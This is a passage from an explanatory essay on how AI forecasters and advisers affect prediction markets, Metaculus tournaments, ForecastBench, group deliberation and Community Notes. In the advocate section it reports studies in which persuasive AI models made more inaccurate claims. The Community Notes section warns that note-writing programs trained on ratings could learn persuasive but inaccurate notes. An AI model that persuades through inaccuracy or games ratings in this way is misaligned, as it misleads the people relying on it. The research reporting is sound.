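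Traders also give up interest on money tied up in a bet, and cheaper AI doesn't reduce that cost. Suppose a contract that settles in a year costs 92 cents and is really worth 95. Buying it earns 3.3% on average, so a trader who can get 4% from a savings account won't correct the price. Paying interest on the money held for bets would help, but it wouldn't bring in traders who are willing to lose money.

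Someone who wants an answer therefore has to pay for it, and Buterin accepts that small markets may need subsidies. Works in Progress points out that everyone else can then read the price for free, so each potential sponsor has a reason to let someone else pay. A sponsor could also hire one good forecasting team, which would explain its reasoning as well as give a probability. AI strengthens this alternative because a company can ask several agents for their forecasts and reasons without opening a market. If it owns all the agents, it can tell them to share what they know.

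Markets are more useful when the agents belong to different people who don't want to give their information away, because a market can pay the agents to reveal some of it.

### Pooling clues and finding them

Galanis gave the agents their clues before trading began. Better models may soon combine such clues almost perfectly, but someone first has to collect them from the people who know them. If no agent has been told about the secretary's permit, none of them can infer it from the others' trades.

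AI agents could look for such facts. Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news company, imagines thousands of them emailing people questions, paying for new information and commissioning private polls. This could recover some of the knowledge that markets lose when people stop trading. The secretary stayed out of the bridge market because her clue would have earned her only 88 cents, less than her time was worth. If answering a text message took only 25 cents' worth of her time, an AI could pay her 50 cents for the clue and still make 38 cents.

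But the AI has to know whom to ask. If it contacts ten people to find one with a clue, and each wants 25 cents for answering, the clue costs $2.50 and isn't worth buying. Someone who gets paid for any answer can also make one up without risking their own money, which a trader can't do. The AI could offer the secretary a share of its profit instead of a fixed fee, which would give her more reason to tell the truth. She may still refuse if the council expects her to keep the permit confidential.

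## Forecasting platforms with AI forecasters

A forecasting platform can use what the council secretary knows without anyone having to bet against her. She enters a probability, and the platform combines it with other people's. She pays no spread and can't lose money to a better-informed trader, so a stronger AI doesn't raise her costs. But she may start copying the AI's forecasts, or lose interest once it regularly outranks her.

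### How Metaculus combines and scores forecasts

For each question, Metaculus publishes a community prediction, which is the median of users' forecasts with extra weight on recent ones. In an example from Metaculus, Alex says 80%, Bailey says 60% and Cedar says 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. It would still be 60% if Cedar had said 1%.

A median protects the forecast against wild guesses, but it also ignores how strongly one well-informed person disagrees. If eight people say 50% and the secretary says 95%, the community prediction stays at 50% unless she persuades some of the others in the comments. In a market, she could move the price as far as her money allowed.

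Metaculus leaves bots out of all combined forecasts by default and labels any version that includes them, according to its general FAQ as of October 2025. The rules of its *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026), a tournament for bots, also refer to the "human community prediction". But people who ask a chatbot for a probability and enter it as their own still count as human forecasters.

Metaculus scores forecasters on the logarithm of p, the probability they gave to what actually happened. Its tournaments use the Peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else:

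Peer score = 100 × ( ln p − the average of ln p among the other forecasters )

If the event in the example happens, Alex scores +84, Bailey +41 and Cedar −124. Apart from rounding, the scores on a question always add up to zero. As Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, forecasters maximise their expected score by entering the probability they really believe. The platform averages each forecaster's score over the time a question is open, counting any time before their first forecast as 0, so good forecasters gain by starting early.

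The community prediction on Metaculus beats most of the people who contribute to it, so forecasters can earn a decent score by copying it. To discourage copying, Metaculus hides the prediction for a while after many tournament questions open.

### Level with the professionals

Metaculus also runs tournaments for bots. It pays professional forecasters to answer some of the same questions and hides their forecasts from the bots. It compares the combined forecast of ten professionals with the combined forecast of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question in each season. A negative score means the professionals did better.

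| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points is like one team assigning the right answer a probability of 60% and the other 73%, while a gap of 0.26 points is like 60% and 60.2%. The p-value for the summer result is 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time.

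Teams can get close scores with different forecasts. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Only the best bots do this well. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals. Individual professionals also did better than the near-tie between teams suggests, since four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

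People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which runs three times a year. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In the summer Cup, AI systems took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). According to Astral Codex Ten, each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who finishes first. The comparison between teams is better evidence of skill.

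In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, attributes the bots' success mainly to how much they can read. He says an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. All of this information was public, but few human forecasters would have had the time or the languages to find it.

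### The claim of parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The p-value for the top system, made by the company Cassi, was 0.41. On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

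With a p-value of 0.41, the difference between the two is not statistically significant, but this does not show that they are equal. The institute called the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected a week later in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had made their ForecastBench predictions in July 2024, working mostly alone and updating little. Good Judgment points to randomised trials in which teams beat individuals, so the benchmark probably understates what superforecasters can do at their best. It also objects that some "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend largely on looking up data.

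The age of the human forecasts matters because AI systems and people have answered different questions. On market questions, ForecastBench compares them by how much each beats the market price. If AI traders have made prices more accurate since 2024, beating the price has become harder, and the comparison would understate the AI systems' relative skill. It would overstate that skill if prices have become less accurate. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should reduce this problem.

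Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. An AI system only matched the market's accuracy, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based estimates. Superforecasters did better than both. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI had been below 90. The Fed did cut rates, but one such case is weak evidence of greater skill, because a forecaster who says 92% before an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0064, very close to the perfect score of 0.

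Good Judgment's reply also says that Metaculus' professionals had beaten bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly comparison. That was true through 2025 but not in spring or summer 2026.

### A ceiling near human skill

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They argued that trained people already forecast these events about as well as anyone can, because most of the remaining error is due to chance.

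Suppose the best possible forecast for every question in a set is 70%. A perfect forecaster would have an average Brier score of 0.21, and one who always said 65% would score 0.2125. When forecasters are close to the best possible score, even a real difference in skill is hard to detect and has little practical value.

We would expect the near-ties of 2026 if this argument is right, but also if bots were about to overtake the professionals. The bot team improved by almost 20 points between the second quarter of 2025 and summer 2026, and two close seasons can't show that the improvement has stopped. The professionals may also be improving. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) notes that they use AI too, and cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made forecasts 24–28% more accurate.

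The ceiling also depends on what information forecasters have. An AI that has read everything public may already forecast as well as public information allows, but the secretary's news about the permit would still improve its forecast of the bridge's opening.

Nobody has compared AI with human forecasters as carefully on less standard questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, believes AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. But he says the remaining challenges include conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

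### When a weaker forecaster still helps

Combining an AI's forecasts with a person's can beat the AI alone, even if the AI is clearly better, provided they make different mistakes. A forecast's error is its distance from the probability that everyone's combined information would justify. Let a be the typical size of the AI's errors, h the typical size of the person's, and r the correlation between their errors, which is the degree to which the two are wrong in the same direction on the same questions.

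If a platform gives the person's forecast a weight of w and the AI's the rest, the error variance (the average squared error) of the combination is

w²h² + (1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w) · r·a·h

This assumes that neither forecaster is consistently too high or too low. Giving the person a small weight lowers the error variance only if r is below a/h. The best weight is

w = ( a² − r·a·h ) / ( a² + h² − 2·r·a·h )

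Suppose the person's errors are one and a half times the size of the AI's, so a = 1 and h = 1.5.

| Error correlation | Best weight for the person | Fall in error variance compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 4% |
| 0.67 | 0% | 0% |

Adding a person's forecast to an AI's helps only if the weights are roughly right. At a correlation of 0.3, weighting the two equally would make the error variance about 4% higher than the AI's alone. The operators of a platform that averages human and AI forecasts could therefore conclude that people make its forecasts worse, when the platform is only giving them too much weight.

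The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. If the AI's errors halve in size and the person's stay the same, the correlation between their errors has to be below 0.33 for the person to help at all.

Metaculus' professionals are in a much better position because they are about as accurate as the best bots. This puts a/h close to 1, so each team should get about half the weight at any correlation below 1. If the correlation were 0.6, combining the teams' forecasts would cut the error variance by 20%. Metaculus could test this by scoring a combined forecast on the questions both teams answered.

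The rule doesn't suit private clues, because averaging forecasts doesn't add up the evidence behind them. In the first section's example, the secretary's clue would raise the AI's 94% to 97%, but averaging the AI's forecast with her own 67% would lower it. Her information helps only if somebody adds it to the AI's evidence, which she could do herself by starting from the AI's forecast and doubling the odds. Seeing the AI's forecast first can therefore be useful to someone with a fact the AI lacks.

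### Why a thousand bots can be worth two

The same reasoning applies to groups. If n forecasters all have an error variance of s², and any two of them have an error correlation of r, the error variance of their average is

s² · ( r + (1 − r)/n )

As n grows, the error variance of the average falls towards r·s² but never below it. With a correlation of 0.6, the average of ten bots has 64% of one bot's error variance, and the average of 274 bots still has about 60%. Averaging just two bots with unrelated errors would reduce it to 50%, which is lower than even a thousand of the correlated bots can achieve.

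These figures assume that all the bots are equally good. In reality, the extra bots on Metaculus are weaker, which explains how a larger team can do worse. Metaculus tried different team sizes with the spring results. Teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, while larger ones got steadily worse until the decline levelled off at around 50. (It takes the median on yes-or-no questions, but medians can't remove a shared error either.)

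Suppose ten people join a team of ten equally good bots. Each person's errors are one and a half times the size of a bot's and have a correlation of 0.3 with everyone else's, human or bot. With the best weights, the people together get a third of the total weight, and the error variance falls by 10%. Adding 264 more equally good bots instead would reduce it by 6%.

Bot makers already look for forecasters with different errors, but mostly among other AIs. According to Metaculus, the maker of the best open-source bot added xAI's Grok to its group of models partly for this reason, and the company Mantic kept a specially trained model in an experimental group of four. People could serve the same purpose if they don't get their forecasts from the same models.

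### How much AI gains from seeing the price

ForecastBench shows the market price to people and to many of the AI systems before they forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what someone would score on market questions by submitting that price. The benchmark's index converts Brier scores to a scale on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores about 50.

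| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (from 2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without seeing the market price, the baseline models barely beat someone who always says 50%. Seeing the price raised their score by more than 16 points, but they would have scored higher still by submitting it unchanged. Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price and found that 442 were significantly worse. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none were significantly better. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest to beating the price significantly, and both look better than it if tested on their own.

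These baseline models depended almost entirely on forecasts from people or other programs. If the markets closed, the models' accuracy on such questions would drop to little better than chance, so an AI that gets its forecast from the market price can't replace the traders who set that price.

But the result doesn't extend to all AI forecasters. Metaculus points out that ForecastBench's baseline models have no access to current news, which would hurt any forecaster. The bots in Metaculus' own tournaments can search for news and have almost caught up with the professionals without seeing their forecasts. They may still find relevant prices elsewhere. When Metaculus started these tournaments, it tried to choose questions whose probabilities would be hard to look up, because a bot that copied them "would do extremely well".

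A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that an AI copied the price. Good Judgment reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen, which is suspicious. But Dominus found that half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, where any two competent forecasters would nearly agree. Most outside teams don't publish what information they gave their systems. One anonymous entry had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of the price, but that figure doesn't show how it produced them.

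The human forecasters could also see the market price, and one superforecaster wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. The superforecasters' lead over the market price is based on only 57 market questions, so it is also uncertain.

Some of ForecastBench's prices come from Polymarket, where bots do much of the trading, so those prices don't reflect only what humans know. An AI that copies one may be copying another AI.

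### When people copy the AI and the AI copies the crowd

Copying an AI's forecast can make each person more accurate but the crowd's average less accurate. Suppose 25 people forecast a question, each with a typical error of 15 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of 3 points. Suppose an AI has a typical error of 5 points, unrelated to theirs. If everyone copies the AI, each person's typical error falls from 15 points to 5, but the average's rises from 3 to 5.

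Anyone who compares their own record with the AI's should mostly defer to it. Their best forecast gives the AI's forecast 90% of the weight, which reduces their typical error from 15 points to 4.7. But if everyone does this, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of 4.5 points instead of 3, because the correlation between any two people's errors rises from 0 to 0.9 and averaging cancels much less of the error. Combining the AI's forecast with people's original forecasts would reduce the error to 2.6 points.

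Copying the AI does less damage if people already share mistakes. If their errors start with a correlation of 0.1, their average forecast has a typical error of 5.5 points, and copying the AI reduces that error to 4.5. Combining the AI's forecast with their original forecasts would reduce it further, to 3.7. The platform therefore gets a more accurate forecast from the same people if it collects their forecasts before they see the AI's.

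Now suppose the AI also uses the crowd's forecast, because it was reliable in the past. In the example with unrelated errors, the AI should give the crowd's forecast 74% of the weight. Suppose the AI's own estimate on a question is 10 points too high, while people's own views average out to the right answer. If people forecast independently, using the crowd's forecast reduces the AI's error to about 3 points. If they have already given the AI's estimate 90% of the weight, the crowd's forecast is 9 points too high, and the AI's revised forecast is still about 9 points too high. The agreement between the two forecasts looks like confirmation to both the AI's developer and the crowd.

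There is good evidence that people use AI when they forecast. De Neufville says top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. Using AI to find information may do little to make forecasters' errors more alike if they read the sources and reach their own conclusions. Starting from the AI's probability estimate is more likely to do so.

AI systems also use crowd forecasts, as the ForecastBench models and the *Financial Times* test show, but they may do so less as they improve. Metaculus found that a prompt meant to move a model's forecasts towards the community prediction did worse in live forecasting than the original prompt, scoring 2.76 points a question instead of 4.71. It suggests that the community prediction now gives the best bots little useful information. If so, good bots will stop copying people, while people will keep copying the bots. That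 would avoid the loop, but the bots would also miss any private information the crowd still had.

A platform would need to compare people's and bots' errors on similar questions over several years to find out whether error correlation is rising. High agreement alone wouldn't show this, because forecasters also agree more when they all get closer to the truth.

### Prizes, rank and reasons to stay

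Metaculus gives people little financial reason to forecast. Metaculus (2026) offered $5,000 in prizes for the autumn Cup, plus $2,500 if the community prediction beat a guest forecaster. With the spring Cup's 1,130 entrants, $5,000 would come to less than $5 each for four months of questions. When Metaculus advertised the Cup, it also mentioned skill, reputation and helping people understand the news.

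According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), bot makers compete for $175,000 a year, compared with about $15,000 a year across three Cups for human forecasters. Some people who could do either may therefore build a bot instead of forecasting themselves. A good bot can answer many more questions than its maker could, but it can't use what the maker overheard at work unless the maker supplies it, and the tournament rules forbid human involvement in individual forecasts.

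In 2024 the Cup's predecessor was open only to humans, according to Metaculus. Bots may now enter the Cup but cannot win its prize money (Metaculus, 2026). They can still deprive people of the satisfaction of finishing first. The highest-ranked human in the summer Cup finished third on the leaderboard.

Relative scoring can also make people look worse when AIs join. In the example at the start of this section, Bailey scored +41 with a forecast of 60%. If an AI joined with a forecast of 95% and the platform included it in the comparison, Bailey's same forecast would score +12. Someone who judges their progress by this score might think they were getting worse.

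In some past Metaculus tournaments, one person won more than 90% of the prize pool, which discouraged those who fell behind, according to the platform's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*. Since March 2024, prizes have been proportional to the square of a person's total Peer score, so someone with half the winner's score gets a quarter of the winner's prize. If bots could win prize money under this rule, a bot with one and a half times the best person's score would get more than twice that person's prize.

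Contests can also discourage people from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen argued that Metaculus tournaments gave people a reason to withhold information and distort their probabilities to improve their chance of a top place. They were describing an earlier prize system, and the present one rewards honest forecasts more reliably when there are enough questions. But Peer scores still compare forecasters with one another, so explaining a private clue in the comments helps competitors catch up. On a platform that uses the median, a clue that one forecaster keeps private is mostly lost, because a single forecast can barely move the community prediction.

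The professionals have a different reason to take part, since they are paid. Whether customers keep paying them depends on how much those customers value a small gain in accuracy. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. In autumn 2025 the best bots in Metaculus' tournament cost about $1.40 a question to run. A government deciding whether to stockpile a vaccine might pay thousands for a 13% fall in error variance, but a company with a hundred minor questions probably wouldn't.

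So far, figures from Metaculus don't show people leaving the Cup.

| Metaculus Cup | Entrants | Entrants who answered more than 75% of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 551 | 51 |
| Autumn 2025 | 539 | 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 1,130 | 54 |

The number of entrants doubled, while the number of very active ones hardly changed. A simple bot run by Metaculus finished 33rd in spring, ahead of 97% of all entrants but only about 40% of the very active ones. Most entrants are therefore already less accurate than a simple bot or answer too few questions to outscore it, but newcomers still enter.

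These counts end before AI first won the Cup. They also don't show whether the same people returned each season or how many relied on AI for their forecasts. A Cup could keep its 50 or so very active forecasters and still lose most of their independent judgement if they all started from the same model's answer.

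## Deliberation with AI participants

In a meeting, the council secretary can tell everyone that the permit has been granted, whereas on a forecasting site she would only enter a probability. But people in a discussion often fail to pool such facts, because they don't mention what only they know or because they hear others' verdicts before giving their own. An AI in the discussion could reduce both problems or make them worse.

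### Why groups talk about what everyone already knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) demonstrated the first problem. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two each had four good and four bad. When every member read all the facts, 83% of groups chose A.

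In other groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good points, and everyone got a different two. The members could have combined all the information by talking, and they were told that others might have different information. Only 18% of these groups chose A. Where the information was divided in a way that made B look best, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it.

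Psychologists call this a hidden profile, where the facts each person holds favour one option but all the facts together favour another. It is hard to overcome because a fact comes up only if someone who knows it mentions it. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know then has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to mention facts that support their current favourite, so the facts that would change the group's mind are the least likely to come up.

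In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) found that three-person groups talked more about facts everyone knew than about unshared facts, but only discussion of the unshared facts affected the quality of their decisions.

### When later speakers follow earlier ones

A group can lose information when its members speak in turn, even if they all reason perfectly, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). Suppose eleven people answer a yes-or-no question in turn, and each has a private clue that points to the right answer 60% of the time. If the first two both say yes, the third should say yes whatever her own clue suggests, because two clues outweigh one. Her answer tells the fourth person nothing new, so he and everyone after him should also say yes, and the group never learns what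 the last nine clues were.

If people follow their own clue whenever the evidence is balanced, the majority of the eleven is right 69.0% of the time. If they all wrote down their answers before hearing anyone else's, it would be right 75.3% of the time.

An AI that is right 80% of the time would start a cascade as soon as it gave its answer. Each person's clue is much weaker evidence than that answer, so everyone has good reason to repeat it, and the group is right 80% of the time. The cascade happens only because people hear the answer without the evidence behind it.

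### How many votes an AI is worth

The 75.3% is an instance of the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It is the probability that at least six of eleven independent people are right:

P = Σ C(11, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of eleven.

When some voters are more accurate than others and both answers are equally likely at the start, the best rule weights each vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right. A person who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of ln 1.5, and an AI that is right 80% of the time gets ln 4, so the AI's vote should count as much as those of about 3.4 people.

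When the AI is right, the group needs only four of the eleven people to be right, which happens 97.1% of the time. When the AI is wrong, eight people have to be right to outvote it, which happens 29.6% of the time. Overall, the group is right 0.8 × 97.1% + 0.2 × 29.6% = 83.6% of the time.

| How the group decides | How often it is right |
|---|---|
| Eleven people answer in turn | 69.0% |
| Eleven people vote independently | 75.3% |
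| They vote independently and the AI gets one vote | 79.0% |
| Everyone copies the AI | 80.0% |
| They vote independently and the AI counts as 3.4 votes | 83.6% |

Deferring to the AI therefore lowers the group's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, and giving it one equal vote lowers it even more. Some copying can help if the AI has no vote of its own. If three of the eleven people copy it and the other eight vote independently, the majority is right 82.3% of the time, because the copies give the AI roughly the weight its accuracy justifies. Once six people copy it, the other five can never change the result.

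All of this assumes that each voter's errors are independent of everyone else's, including the AI's. Suppose instead that on some questions all eleven people rely on the same newspaper article, which is right 60% of the time. They then vote unanimously and overrule the AI, so the group is right only 60% of the time on those questions. If more than about 15% of questions are like this, the group would do better to copy the AI on every question.

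People may also tend to make the same mistakes as the AI. Suppose they are right 65% of the time when the AI is right, but only 40% of the time when it is wrong. Their average accuracy is still 60%, but the weighted vote is then right 79.6% of the time, so deferring to the AI, which is right 80% of the time, would lose no accuracy.

The benefit of human votes also shrinks quickly as the AI improves. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, adding the votes of eleven independent people with weak clues, each right 60% of the time, raises accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the AI is right more than about 98.9% of the time, the group should follow it even when all eleven people disagree with it. But someone who has seen the signed permit is almost certain to be right about it, and a rule that treats her as right only 60% of the time would waste what she knows.

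### AI as a mediator

An AI can take part in a discussion without voting. A mediator helps people exchange views, an adviser gives its own answer to people who then decide, and an advocate tries to persuade people to adopt a particular position.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a facilitator could help groups share facts that only some members held. In the study, 281 groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Each member's facts alone favoured the second-best city. Some groups had no help, some saw a message asking them to share what they knew, and others had a human or an AI facilitator. The AI was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It had no facts of its own and posted every 90 seconds, often calling on someone who had been quiet.

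| | No help | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| Groups in which everyone contributed a new fact | 39% | 61% |
| Groups that would have chosen the best city by adding up the pros and cons they mentioned | 60% | 63% |
| Groups that chose the best city | 31% | 23% |

Groups with the AI mentioned about three more of the 30 facts, but they didn't choose better. The share that picked the best city was 23%, against 31% without the AI, a difference that could easily be chance. With or without the AI, many groups mentioned enough facts to identify the best city and still chose another. They seemed to give more weight to facts about the city that had looked best at the start than to facts about its rivals. A stronger AI could probably add up the facts itself, but it would then be advising the group on what to choose.

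The best-known AI mediator works on questions without a correct answer. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), mostly at Google DeepMind, describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They call it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups of about five people discuss a question such as whether to lower the voting age:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
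2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them.
3. The system holds a simulated election using these predictions and shows the group the leading statements.
4. The members rank the statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements, and the members rank those too.

In 75 groups, participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs working for a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the AI beats professionals. In the main experiments, groups became less evenly split, and the gap between the shares on each side of an issue grew by about eight percentage points. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions didn't move closer together.

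The system didn't underweight minority views. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But Tessler and colleagues note that the system doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. Their experiments measured agreement, which can increase without the group becoming better informed.

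### AI as an adviser

Medical diagnosis has correct answers, so researchers can measure whether people add anything to an AI. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* compares how physicians and five language models diagnosed 2,133 written cases. The physicians and models worked separately, and a program combined their ranked lists of diagnoses, as in the jury example.

Four of the five models beat the average physician, but adding a single physician's answers to any model's still improved accuracy. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34–54% of cases, and an individual physician had listed it in about a third of those. Models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong, so a second model was less likely than a physician to correct the first one's mistake. The models tested included GPT-4 and Llama 2. Newer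 models that miss fewer diagnoses leave less for a physician to add.

The benefit is less certain when a physician sees the AI's answer and then decides. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians whose first diagnosis was wrong corrected it 35–47% of the time after AI advice, but some whose first diagnosis was right switched to a wrong one. If a physician is right 60% of the time alone, correcting 40% of the errors would add 16 percentage points to their accuracy, but switching away from 27% of the right answers would cancel that gain.

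*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a review of 52 studies of human-AI teams in health care. AI generally helped clinicians, but teams beat both the human alone and the AI alone less often than the reviewers expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either handed the case to the other.

A conversation may work better than one-way advice because each side can give reasons. Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*. Medical students and language models answered multiple-choice questions, discussed them, and answered again.

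| Who talked | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three students (10 groups) | Majority vote | 78.6% | 85.5% |
| Three AI models (1 group) | Majority vote | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| Two AI models (3 pairs) | Better partner | 80.3% | 77.7% |
| A student and GPT-4 Turbo (30 pairs) | Better partner | 76.8% | 82.7% |

Students who answered twice without a discussion hardly improved, so the groups of three gained from talking. In 26 of the 30 mixed pairs, the AI was the better partner at first. Talking to a person who knew less overall raised its accuracy in those pairs from 77.4% to 83.0%.

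Sheffer and colleagues argue that discussion helps when one partner tends to be right on the questions where the other is unsure. On the 19% of questions where the better partner had low confidence, it was right 24.5% of the time and the weaker partner was right 67.0% of the time. But when one AI model was unsure, the other AI models did no better.

The mixed pairs' gains apply only to the questions students chose to discuss, about a third of the total, on which the AI was less accurate and disagreed with them more often. The experiments also used different questions and models, so they don't cleanly compare human and AI partners. Conversation can also make answers worse. In one exchange, a student gave up a correct answer because the AI was confidently wrong, and the student became more certain.

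People may also misjudge how many independent opinions they are hearing. In an experiment described in *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), some participants held a ten-minute text discussion with two AI teammates. Anyone who mistook both for people would think they had heard two independent opinions, but two copies of one model may provide little more information than one.

### AI as an advocate

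An AI that argues for a fixed position can shift everyone's opinion in the same direction. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of such shifts in experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

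The average shift was 9.4 points compared with a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who had disagreed at first. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

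The most effective instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence, but it also made the models' claims less accurate. With that instruction, the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Models that made more claims got more of them wrong, but the false claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

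A tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added only about 1.6 points of persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o that were identical except for their later training differed by 3.5 points. Rewarding a small open model for persuasion made it about as persuasive as the earlier of those two versions. A much more capable AI is therefore not necessarily much more persuasive, and training to persuade could make even a less capable one much more persuasive.

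These participants were paid to talk, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through such conversations otherwise. Each participant also talked to the AI alone. In a group that votes, an AI that pushes every member the same way could affect the majority's decision much more than any one member's. Suppose an AI advocate for the wrong answer cuts each of the eleven voters' chance of being right from 60% to 51%. The majority's chance of being right falls from 75% to 53%. If the advocate argues for the right answer and raises each voter's chance to 69%, the majority is right 91% of the time. Whether the AI helps or harms the group therefore depends on whether whoever instructs it has picked the right side.

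### AI writes and people rate

In Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, contributors write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes to decide which ones are shown. In July 2025 X began letting AI programs write notes too, but left the rating to people.

A note needs more than a majority. X's published algorithm explains each rating as a sum:

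rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If only people on one political side like a note, the last term accounts for their ratings, and the note's helpfulness term stays low. X generally shows a note to everyone only if its helpfulness term exceeds about 0.4, so people who usually disagree have to approve of the note.

This arrangement uses an AI's reading speed without giving it extra votes. A contributor who recognizes the street in a photograph can still reject a fluent note that misidentifies it. But raters' time is limited, so if AI increased the number of notes tenfold and the number of ratings stayed the same, each note would get a tenth as many ratings on average. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) also warn that programs trained to earn good ratings could learn to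 write persuasive but inaccurate notes, and that human writers might lose interest.

The algorithm also depends on independent raters. If people on the left and the right ask the same chatbot whether a note is correct, their agreement looks like agreement across a political divide, though it may reflect only the chatbot's opinion.

### When people stop posting answers

The clearest measurements of people sharing less once AI can answer come from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that activity there fell by about 25% relative to similar sites within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The comparison sites were Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums,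 where ChatGPT was then much less useful.

Experienced and inexperienced users reduced their posting by similar amounts, and the ratings of the remaining posts didn't change significantly. The site therefore lost more than beginners' questions and duplicates. Posting fell more for popular programming languages, which ChatGPT handled best.

Much of this may be harmless, since nobody needs to write an answer that a chatbot already gives correctly. But public answers also help later readers, and language models learned to program partly from sites like this one. When a programmer finds a fix for a new bug in a private chat, other people may never see it.

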